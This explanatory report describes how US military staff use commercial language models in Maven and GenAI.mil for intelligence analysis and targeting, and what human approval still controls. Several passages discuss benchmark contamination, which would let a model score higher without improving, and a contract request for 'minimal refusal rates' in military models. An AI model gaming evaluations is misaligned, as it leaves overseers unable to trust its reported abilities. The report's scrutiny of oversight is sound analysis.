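# Commercial language models in Pentagon threat identification, and human control of weapons

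## From intelligence to the use of force: the basic steps

Military staff in the US Department of Defense use commercial large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to sort intelligence, write reports about possible threats and help prepare lists of targets. The models come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Trump administration has called the department the Department of War since 2025; "the Pentagon" covers both names. The Pentagon says that people remain in charge of the result. An official said in June 2026 that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", in a statement for Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Outsiders have trouble checking such statements because the systems run on classified networks, and much of the public evidence about them comes from journalists who quote unnamed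 people.

### The steps of targeting

In US military usage, targeting means choosing what to act against, in what order and by what means. The latest public edition of the joint doctrine on targeting is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The military revised it in September 2024 and again in April 2026, according to Bloomberg, whose reporters saw the newest text, but has published neither version. Because of these revisions, some details of the 2018 procedure may be out of date.

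Targeting can be deliberate or dynamic. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about early enough to include in a plan. Dynamic targeting deals with those that turn up too late for that, usually within the current 24 hours of operations. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes it as a mistake to assume that buildings are always deliberate targets and vehicles always dynamic ones. For example, a command that faces an enemy with ballistic missiles will keep files on the launchers long before it knows where any one of them is parked.

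Take an invented case. A drone films a long truck under camouflage netting beside a rural road, and someone suspects a mobile missile launcher.

The first step, which the doctrine calls "find", is to **detect** the truck. At this point the truck is only an "emerging target", an object that merits a closer look. Staff may discard it, add it to the no-strike list, pass it to the slower deliberate process, keep watching it, or treat it as a potential target that needs quick handling.

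Next they **identify** it. Analysts turn other sensors on the truck and search the information they already have, such as a satellite image that shows its length, an intercepted radio signal and a week-old report that a missile unit had moved into the district. They need to know what the truck is, exactly where it is and how long it is likely to stay. The doctrine calls a successful result positive identification, which must be based on observation and analysis of the object's characteristics. Under a net, a crane lorry and a launcher can look much the same, so identification depends heavily on how the separate pieces of evidence fit together. Sensors then track the truck. If they lose it, the analysts will probably have to locate and identify it again.

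Threat identification ends with a judgment that the truck is a launcher, belongs to the enemy and is dangerous. Nobody has yet proposed to attack it. A commander who accepts the judgment could still decide to follow the truck to its depot, jam its communications or move troops out of range.

Target nomination begins when someone puts the truck forward for attack and supplies the evidence. The official deliberate process, however, uses the word "nomination" for two separate steps. Staff first nominate an object for development, which opens an electronic folder on it. Once the folder meets a set standard, the object joins a list of candidates. A validation board then checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that say when troops may use force). A part of the force, often the air component, nominates it again only after this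 check, this time for action in a particular period.

Intelligence agencies can vet a candidate target before it reaches the board, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff make this optional because they reason that vetting every candidate would overwhelm the agencies. They reserve it for cases where the commander sees a high risk that analysts have misidentified the object, or that it has civilian as well as military uses. The agencies' replies do not bind the commander. This arrangement is least likely to catch mistakes made with confidence, because a truck that everyone takes for an obvious launcher may reach the board without any outside check on its identification.

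A commander must then **approve** the attack. In the deliberate process, the commander accepts, rejects or amends a ranked list of targets. In the dynamic process, the decision may concern a single truck, and a subordinate with delegated authority may make it. Before the decision, staff validate the target, estimate the harm to civilians, match a weapon to the target and recommend an option. The same general standards of care apply to both processes, though according to the doctrine, staff may know less about a dynamic target when the attack goes ahead.

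To **strike**, or "engage", the controlling headquarters sends the order to an aircraft or a missile battery, and the people who carry it out keep checking that the object is what the order describes. Finally, staff **assess** whether the weapon hit, what damage it did, and whether to attack again. A confirmed miss can quickly lead to a second strike. Otherwise, the military usually waits for fuller information.

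### Image recognition and language models

Software entered this sequence near the beginning. On 26 April 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work signed the memo that created the "Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team", better known as Project Maven, according to C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018). The team began with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Their problem was that drones had recorded millions of hours of video, far more than analysts could watch.

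The team used computer vision, software that finds objects in pictures. Engineers take many images in which people have marked trucks, buildings and other objects, and adjust the program until its marks match the human ones. The program then draws boxes around objects in new footage and labels them from a fixed list. Maven's first list had 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that the program would help an analyst do two or three times as much work. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* quotes him as saying that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

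Google supplied some of the software under an 18-month contract that it signed in September 2017. When its employees found out, more than 4,000 signed a letter against the work and at least a dozen resigned, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), though later accounts give somewhat different numbers. In the letter, employees argued that Google "should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud division, told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. The company then published principles that ruled out work on weapons. It has since dropped that restriction, and in 2026 it signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon. Hundreds of employees again objected, but they appeared to have less leverage (Nolan,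 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, now provides its descendant, the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of military data and supports targeting. Language models, which were added later, let a much wider range of users ask the system questions in ordinary English, as Pigman (2026) explained in *AI at war* for the news agency AFP.

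A large language model produces text one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts the next fragment well. Further training on rated or corrected answers makes it better at following instructions. When an analyst types a question, the program calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The analyst can supply documents with the question, perhaps forty intelligence reports. These change the probabilities, which allows the model to summarise material that was not in its training data.

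That procedure does not guarantee that the summary matches the forty reports. A model sometimes produces a fluent statement that its sources do not support, which engineers call a hallucination. Developers add checks, such as links from each claim to a document, and these help, but an analyst still has to follow the links.

In March 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was mainly sifting reports for the military, according to an unnamed source "directly familiar" with its military capabilities, cited in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. The source said that Claude summarised findings, identified patterns and found relevant material faster than an analyst could, and that people still ran the targeting process. CBS News does not independently confirm this account.

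The two kinds of software fail differently, and this affects how a person can check them. Suppose that image-recognition software labels the truck a launcher. It can be wrong in only a few ways, and testers can count the misses and false alarms on footage where they already know the answer. An analyst who doubts the label can look at the same frame. Now suppose that a language model writes: "The vehicle is consistent with the launcher reported in the district last week." That sentence contains a description, an inference and a claim about another document. To check it, the analyst has to open last week's report, see whether it says what the model claims, and then find out whether some other report, which the model left out, describes a crane lorry at the same spot. This is much of the reading that the summary was supposed to save. (Many current language models accept images as well as text,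 so the difference lies in what comes out more than in what goes in.)

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system informs or recommends a military decision but does not itself release a weapon. Software that ranks suspected launchers for an officer is one example, however sophisticated it is. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that searches an area, selects a truck and dives into it would qualify, even if its software were quite simple. The distinction depends much more on what the human does than on the technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out.

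The same primer matches the policy's categories to three common phrases:

| Phrase | What the human does | The suspected launcher |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects the target before the weapon engages it | An officer picks the truck, and a guided missile steers itself there |
| On the loop | Watches and can stop the weapon | The weapon picks the truck and attacks unless the officer halts it |
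| Out of the loop | Takes no further part after activation | The weapon picks the truck and attacks |

These phrases describe weapons, and applying them to software that gives advice stretches their meaning. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons covers only weapon systems, so a program that merely recommends targets appears to fall outside it. Even specialists often fail to distinguish between the different classes of autonomous weapon, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues.

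Some analysts think the line between advice and weapon is in the wrong place. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, responded by proposing to treat targeting software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right whenever it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that software that chooses a target and directs a drone to it has made the lethal decision, which the drone only carries out. The argument is persuasive for software that acts alone, but the proposal would not change the status of a program that waits for an officer's approval, because that approval is a further human intervention.

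The difference between a human "in" the loop and "on" the loop matters in the military's plans. In passages that Bloomberg quoted, the unpublished doctrine of April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which leaves open which decisions count as critical and whether classifying a truck as a launcher is one of them.

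### The question of what an approval controls

If a human approves each strike but a model has shaped what that human sees, what does the approval control?

In the launcher case, suppose a language model has searched four hundred reports, drawn on twelve of them, written the paragraph that identifies the truck as a launcher, and ranked the truck above nine other candidates. An officer reads the paragraph and approves the strike. This meets the usual definition of a human in the loop, because a person selected the target and no weapon would have been fired without the approval. The officer controls whether the missile is fired, but controls the judgment that the truck is a launcher only if they have the time, the access and some reason to go back to the reports. The officer's approval also does not address any real launcher that the model left off the list.

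Commanders relied on other people's summaries long before language models existed. Under the 2018 doctrine, specialists condense each target folder into a short brief, and the overall commander normally hears a summary of the resulting plan. A tired analyst can leave out the report about the crane lorry as easily as a program can, but a commander can ask the analyst what the brief omitted and how sure they were of it. An officer can type the same questions into a language model, but somebody then has to check its answers against the reports too.

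## How commercial models reach military networks

The language models that Pentagon staff use began as commercial products. Before an analyst can ask one about a suspected launcher, the Pentagon has to sign a contract with its maker, find a secure place to run it, and connect it to intelligence reports.

### The agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps, such as searching files and then drafting a document. The CDAO (2025) also said that staff could already use commercial models through other systems, including the Army's workspace for language models and the Maven Smart System. Maven therefore had generative models before the new awards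 could have produced anything.

A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and actual spending started far lower. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that in spring 2026 the Pentagon had committed about $2 million under OpenAI's agreement. A separate contract to train Cyber Command staff on an AI platform had brought OpenAI about $3.5 million.

The awards were prototype agreements, which free the Pentagon from some of the usual purchasing rules so that it can try out new technology quickly. Anthropic's prototypes were to be fine-tuned, or trained further, on Pentagon data, according to Calibre Defence.

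The text of the agreements was not public until journalists sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. They obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, and describe them in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The contracts list intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as areas in which the companies and the Pentagon would refine the models.

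The companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". In context, the threats are those that the companies' own future models might pose, not enemy attacks. The stated reason is that AI developers can see the next wave of models coming and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. Her objection is serious, but it concerns the safety of AI models, not the identification of military threats such as missile launchers.

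Other clauses relate more directly to threat identification. The Pentagon may give the companies "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats" so that they can develop suitable technology, and Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. Later versions of the contracts require additional products, but the government blacked out their descriptions. The public text confirms that the Pentagon wanted these models for intelligence analysis, but does not show whether anyone ordered a tool that writes threat reports or nominates targets.

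### GenAI.mil and its user counts

Most Pentagon staff access these models through GenAI.mil, a website that opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude but dropped the plan after the dispute over contract terms.

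All three assistants are cleared only for unclassified information, some of it sensitive. An analyst may not paste a secret report about the launcher into any of them. This could change. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said at the launch that the Pentagon would later bring models "to the higher classification levels" (DefenseScoop, 2025). Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, still described this as a plan in July 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

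The number of users grew quickly and then levelled off. Michael counted 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million people on GenAI.mil in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). On about 1 May, the Pentagon reported more than 1.3 million users within five months, according to Qazinform's *Pentagon signs AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, others*. Stanley gave a figure of 1.7 million in early July, and MeriTalk reported "more than 1.7 million unique users", out of over three million personnel, at the end of August.

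These seem to be counts of everyone who has ever logged in to the site. *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (The Next Web) called the June total "daily users", but two weeks later the CDAO (2026) said only that 1.6 million people "have used" the platform. Some of them had little choice, because GenAI.mil was the "mandated platform" for Navy users, a spokesperson for the service told Vincent. The figures for agents, small programs that staff build on top of a model, are even harder to interpret. The Pentagon claimed hundreds of thousands of them in May and June, while Stanley spoke of more than 100,000 custom agents in July, so they may have been counting different things.

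None of these figures measures threat work. The reported uses are mostly office tasks such as job descriptions, travel forms and reports to Congress. If 300 analysts used a language model on a secret network every day to identify missile launchers, GenAI.mil's totals would not include them. Even if they were included, 300 people would be too few to notice in a total of 1.7 million.

### The January 2026 strategy

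A month after GenAI.mil opened, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to speed up. He issued three memoranda on 9 January 2026 and gave a speech about them three days later (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). The main memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each has a single leader, reports monthly, and was due to give a first demonstration within six months.

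Agent Network is the project closest to targeting. In the memo, Hegseth describes it as AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the targeting sequence, from detection to assessment. "Decision support" suggests that a person would still decide, but the software would apparently also help carry out the attack, since the description includes "execution". Hegseth does not explain how the two fit together.

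Two of the projects are labeled "intelligence", though neither is clearly about finding targets. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence, the study of foreign equipment, into new American weapons "in hours not years". It would help engineers respond to a new enemy launcher more than it would help an analyst find one. Project Grant is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That description is too vague to show what the software would do.

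Hegseth told the CDAO to get vendors' newest models to the military within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". Intelligence officials had 30 days to set up ways of opening their data to AI. Any office that refuses a data request from the CDAO must justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth gave the acquisition office 180 days, until about 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The dispute with Anthropic centres on this demand.

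Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. A fair argument for updating often is that a newer model may well make fewer mistakes than one from last year. But it may also make different mistakes, which people used to the old version will not expect. The memo applies the same 30-day rule to drafting a travel form and identifying a launcher, and gives no way of weighing these risks for a particular task.

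Future funding for AI projects will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Usage is much easier to measure, so a manager who wants to keep a project funded has a reason to increase the number of users, whether or not the tool improves anyone's judgment.

### Models on classified networks

Early in 2026 Claude was the only commercial language model available on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. OpenAI agreed to deploy its models there at the end of February, just as the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Reflection and Oracle. Some early reports list seven because they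 leave out Oracle.

An agreement does not mean a model is already running, and not all of these companies are there mainly to supply one. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle operate large clouds, and NVIDIA is best known for its chips. Michael gave the clearest account of what had changed when he spoke to reporters on 10 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, all the work in Maven had moved months earlier, and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

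| Vendor | Unclassified work on GenAI.mil | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, since December 2025 | Agreement announced by May 2026; no named system confirmed |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, since 31 August 2026 | Agreement in February 2026; in use in Maven, according to Michael |
| xAI | Grok, since 31 August 2026 | Agreement announced by May 2026; in use in Maven, according to Michael |
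| Anthropic | Claude never joined | Once the only model; about 90 percent replaced by September 2026, according to Michael |

Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He is a party to the dispute with Anthropic, so readers should treat his account with some caution. Preference and speed are also weak evidence of accuracy. An analyst may well prefer the model that produces a clear paragraph about the launcher in four seconds, and learn only much later that the paragraph was wrong.

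His best argument for the change, which doesn't depend on the dispute, is that relying on a single vendor would leave troops with an inferior tool if that vendor fell behind. Having several models also lets users ask two of them about the same truck and compare the answers. But it requires more testing, since each model can fail in its own way.

### From the vendor to the analyst's screen

The first practical step is accreditation. The Pentagon assigns cloud systems an "Impact Level" based on how sensitive their data is. Level 5, which covers GenAI.mil, is the highest for unclassified information. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and Level 7 seems to cover systems above secret. An official reviews a system's security and, if satisfied, signs an Authorization to Operate. Other offices can accept this authorization instead of repeating the review, and Hegseth wants them to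 do so faster.

Accreditation deals mainly with whether outsiders can get in and whether data can leak out, so a model can pass every security check and still mistake a crane lorry for a launcher.

The next step is **hosting** the model. Google runs the GenAI.mil version of Gemini on its own commercial cloud, which has federal approval and Level 5 authorization, according to Google Cloud (2025). Secret and top secret work requires separate data centres. Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that Oracle operates ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, some of them for top secret programs. The usual method on a closed network is to copy the finished model, as one very large file, onto servers inside it, so that questions and answers stay within the network. The company that made the model and the company that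 owns the servers can be different, which may complicate the question of who can read the logs.

A newly installed model knows nothing about last week's reports. Engineers usually solve this with **retrieval**, which works roughly as follows:

1. Software cuts the available documents into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The analyst types a question, such as "What do we know about missile units in this district?", and the software turns that into numbers too.
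3. A search program finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, ideally leaving out anything the analyst has no clearance to read.
4. The software pastes perhaps twenty of these passages into the model's input, together with the question.
5. The model writes an answer from them, often with links to the documents.

The public examples are unclassified. In June 2026 the CDAO began connecting Gemini to GAMECHANGER, a searchable collection of Pentagon policy documents. At GenAI.mil's launch the CDAO said that retrieval, together with Google Search, "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". Retrieval generally does reduce hallucinations, but the CDAO gave no error rate to support "dramatically".

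The search step can also introduce a mistake that is hard to notice. Suppose the report about the crane lorry calls it "a heavy recovery vehicle" and never mentions missiles. The search program may rank that report fortieth and pass on only the top twenty. The model then writes an accurate summary of those twenty, with working links, but the one report that would have changed the analyst's mind is missing. Clearance rules can also keep reports out of the results, so two analysts with different permissions may get different answers to the same question. If Hegseth's data orders work as intended, the software will have more reports to search. The right one will then be more likely to be in the collection, but it will also have to outrank more reports to reach the top twenty.

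A commercial vendor can **update** a model on its public website overnight, but on a closed network someone has to bring in the new file, check it and install it. Getting a new product approved takes much longer than the 30 days Hegseth allows for the newest models. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that the company's assistant was coming, and staff could use it from 31 August, more than six months later. Updates to an approved product should be quicker, but the Pentagon does not appear to have said how often it meets the 30-day target.

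### What the vendor can still see and change

The military version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil keeps its data inside its own environment, and OpenAI does not train on that data, according to Fortune (2026). Vendors seem to have limited knowledge of classified work. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. Michael has also said that a senior executive at an AI company, which he did not name, raised questions about whether its software had played a part in a successful military operation, which suggests that the executive did not have access to the logs.

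OpenAI appears to have kept a larger role. According to a summary in Briefly's *OpenAI shares its contract language and 'red lines'*, the company says its classified agreement leaves it in full control of its "safety stack", the software that screens requests and answers, and keeps its own cleared staff involved. According to a contract document dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, OpenAI engineers can work alongside military users, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Those engineers could learn a good deal about how people use the model, but what they may report back to the company is not public.

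How much a vendor can change depends on whether a restriction is trained into the model or applied by a separate filter. If developers trained the model to refuse certain requests, every copy of the model file has that tendency. A separate filter is easier to change, and whoever runs it decides what it blocks. Michael has warned that under some older contracts a model could "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke the vendor's terms. He described this as a theoretical possibility and gave no example.

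Whether the military has a less restrictive model is disputed. One of the released OpenAI documents contains a request for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the language, and that the final contract omits it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer told The Intercept the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Biddle also found a separate page, signed by both sides on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI accepted some version of the document.

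### Tests before fielding

ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil "after months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Much less is publicly known about tests of how well models do intelligence work.

A useful test for threat identification would start with several hundred old cases in which investigators later learned the truth. Testers would give the model the reports that analysts had at the time, including the misleading ones, and count how often it named the wrong object, made a claim that no report supported, or left out contrary evidence. They would compare the results with those of analysts working alone, and repeat the test whenever the model or the search software changed, which would be a lot of work with a new model every month.

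The 2025 agreements let the Pentagon give the companies "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", which are sets of test questions, usually with known answers. A company that has the questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, which will raise the model's score even if it is no better at new cases. To prevent this, the Pentagon would need to withhold some questions, and it may do so.

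In his memo, Hegseth lists "test and evaluation" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He orders only one benchmark, for "objectivity", by which he means freedom from ideological tuning. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* points out that the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year contains binding requirements that apply alongside the 30-day rule. Because these are set by law, the board cannot waive them.

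Outsiders who ask for test results tend to get very little. The Air Force released records of one generative AI test as whole pages of redactions, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February contract document. The released papers from Google and xAI have no such section, but those companies' classified-network contracts, which The Intercept is still waiting for, may include one.

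Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew that a model regularly missed launchers under a certain kind of netting would buy more of that netting. But the Pentagon could still publish who runs the tests, whether they repeat them for each new version, and whether a poor result can stop a release. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a July letter that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" for the models and had not told Congress how it uses them. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, a bipartisan Senate bill would require more reporting on commercial models already in use, but its guidance for the large AI contractors would be voluntary.

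## How a language model works inside a targeting system

In public sources, a commercial language model comes closest to a target list in the Maven Smart System. On the screen, Palantir's program is mainly a map. Behind it, software collects data from many sensors and offices, displays the results of several AI models, and passes a target from the analyst who finds it to the officer who orders an attack. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Much of what outsiders know about its structure comes from Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which two researchers drew together in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

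### The parts of the system

US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The sources include drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports. Many older systems used incompatible formats, so analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. This is one man's estimate, but it suggests that much of Maven's value comes from putting the data in one place.

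A possible target passes through roughly five stages, although staff can enter the sequence at different points and go back.

| Stage | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds and reports arrive | Images, video, signals and text | A record is years out of date, or no sensor covered the area |
| Image recognition | A box around an object, with a label | The software misses a launcher, or labels a crane lorry as one |
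| Linking of records | One file on each object | Two vehicles share a file, or one vehicle has two |
| Language model | An answer, summary, ranked list or draft plan | The text omits contrary evidence or adds a claim that no source supports |
| Human review | A proposal that someone has accepted, edited or rejected | The reviewer has too little time, or sees only the summary |

The image-recognition models draw a yellow box around an object in a satellite picture or drone video, and a user can confirm or correct the label. Even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms when the target objects are rare. Suppose a district contains 10,000 vehicles, ten of them missile launchers, and the software catches 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. It will flag nine or ten launchers and about a hundred other vehicles, so only about one box in twelve contains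 a launcher. Analysts need other evidence to tell which ones do.

Humans may be doing less checking at this stage. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has produced Maven's image-recognition models. Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency, said Maven would begin sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to combatant commands by June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It is unclear whether this began on schedule.

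Palantir has published little about how Maven links records. Software of this kind usually compares the position, time and type of each sighting. If a vehicle marked in last night's image and a radio signal from last week match closely enough, the software treats them as coming from the same truck. A wrong match can put a real launcher's signal in the file of a crane truck parked nearby. Double-counted evidence is harder to notice. If Tuesday's report relies on Monday's intercept and both end up in the file, there appear to be two independent pieces of evidence against the truck when there is only one.

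Language models reach Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP. CSIS found three tools of this kind in the company's documents:

- **Maven Threads** lets staff ask questions about documents they upload.
- **Maven Agent Studio** provides assistants connected to an organisation's own data and tools.
- **Maven Logic** lets people who cannot program build functions that call a language model. One could, for example, pull every vehicle sighting out of each new report.

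Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of image detections. He said they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Some of the work is clerical, such as looking up the rules on sharing a document with an ally.

Software other than the language model matches weapons to targets. Once an officer has picked a target, a recommendation algorithm can rank the available aircraft and missile batteries, and the officer can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The number of combinations grows quickly. There are more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten aircraft to ten targets, one each, and ordinary software is better suited to this kind of problem than a language model.

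According to Defense One, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. This saves time, but it also leaves an analyst with fewer separate places to notice that two sources disagree.

### One query through the chain

The following example is a reconstruction from public demonstrations and documents. Where they lack detail, the example uses the usual method of connecting a language model to a database. The truck, the numbers and the questions are fictional.

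One of Palantir's demonstrations begins with an alert about unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery, according to NDTV's summary of a Wired report. In the example used here, the alert concerns a long vehicle under netting. Image recognition has labelled it a missile launcher with a score of 0.71 out of 1, and the linking software has added the picture to a file that already contains a radio intercept from the district.

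The analyst types: "Which missile launchers have appeared in this district in the past 48 hours, and what is the evidence for each?"

1. The language model turns the sentence into a database search, with an object type, an area and a time limit.
2. Ordinary software runs the search and returns nine files, each with coordinates.
3. A second search adds passages from related intelligence reports.
4. The model receives all of this as input and writes a list of nine vehicles, with the truck at the top and two sentences of evidence for each.
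5. The analyst opens the picture and some of the reports, deletes one entry, and asks what to do about the truck.

In a 2023 Palantir video, reported by Vice, the operator asks the chatbot to guess what the enemy units might be, orders a drone to look, and requests several plans of attack. The video showed capabilities that Palantir planned and the military did not yet have. In the reconstruction, the analyst gets three draft plans: keep a drone over the truck, jam its communications, or attack it. If an officer chooses to attack, the matching software ranks the aircraft, and the officer can send the order from the same screen.

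The answer could mislead the analyst without containing any false sentences. Suppose a report from six days ago identified the vehicle as a crane lorry, but the 48-hour limit excluded it. Suppose also that a real launcher two kilometres away is labelled "lorry", so the search for launchers did not return it and the model could not rank it. To find either problem, the analyst would have to think of running a different search.

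Other errors are easier to catch. The model may turn a doubtful score of 0.71 into "satellite imagery shows a launcher", but the analyst can open the image and see how little is visible under the net. Coordinates should come straight from the file, because if the model writes them out as text, one wrong digit in the second decimal place of a latitude moves the target by at least a kilometre.

### Claude's arrival in Maven

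Press accounts give different dates for Claude's arrival in Maven. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) dates the merger to late 2024. A Washington Post report, partly reprinted in The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), describes the pairing as maturing into a daily tool "over the last year", meaning mostly 2025.

Palantir and Anthropic announced on 7 November 2024 that Claude had become available in AIP "earlier this month", on servers accredited for secret information. They listed tasks such as finding patterns in data, reviewing documents and helping officials with urgent decisions, but did not mention Maven. Claude could therefore have reached Maven by this route in November 2024 at the earliest, and Maven's users may have received it somewhat later.

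### Conflicting accounts of Claude's role

Two unnamed people told the Washington Post that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked them by importance while planners prepared for a possible strike on Iran (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The Guardian reported that Palantir's system also recommends weapons, taking account of stockpiles and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike (cited in The Decoder, *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*).

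Vincent Carchidi, an analyst at a defence market research firm, thinks these reports overstate Claude's role. In Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, he argues that Maven is the important system and that Claude is a late addition that works as an interface and coordinates the other modules. The software that combines data and assesses bomb damage is older than any large language model. He writes that Claude does not detect objects in images and "does not directly provide targeting recommendations". He acknowledges that his description of Maven's structure is somewhat speculative, and he relies on Shashank Joshi of The Economist for his description of Claude's role. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) is a shorter version of the same article, so it is not an independent source.

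A third group of sources describes software that mostly reads and writes text. The person who spoke to CBS News said that Claude mainly sifted and summarised reports. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that Maven can search large collections of intelligence reports and can draft summaries or possible courses of action, but the Pentagon would not give examples from Iran. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, mentions software that sifts intercepted messages in several languages, though only as something militaries might use.

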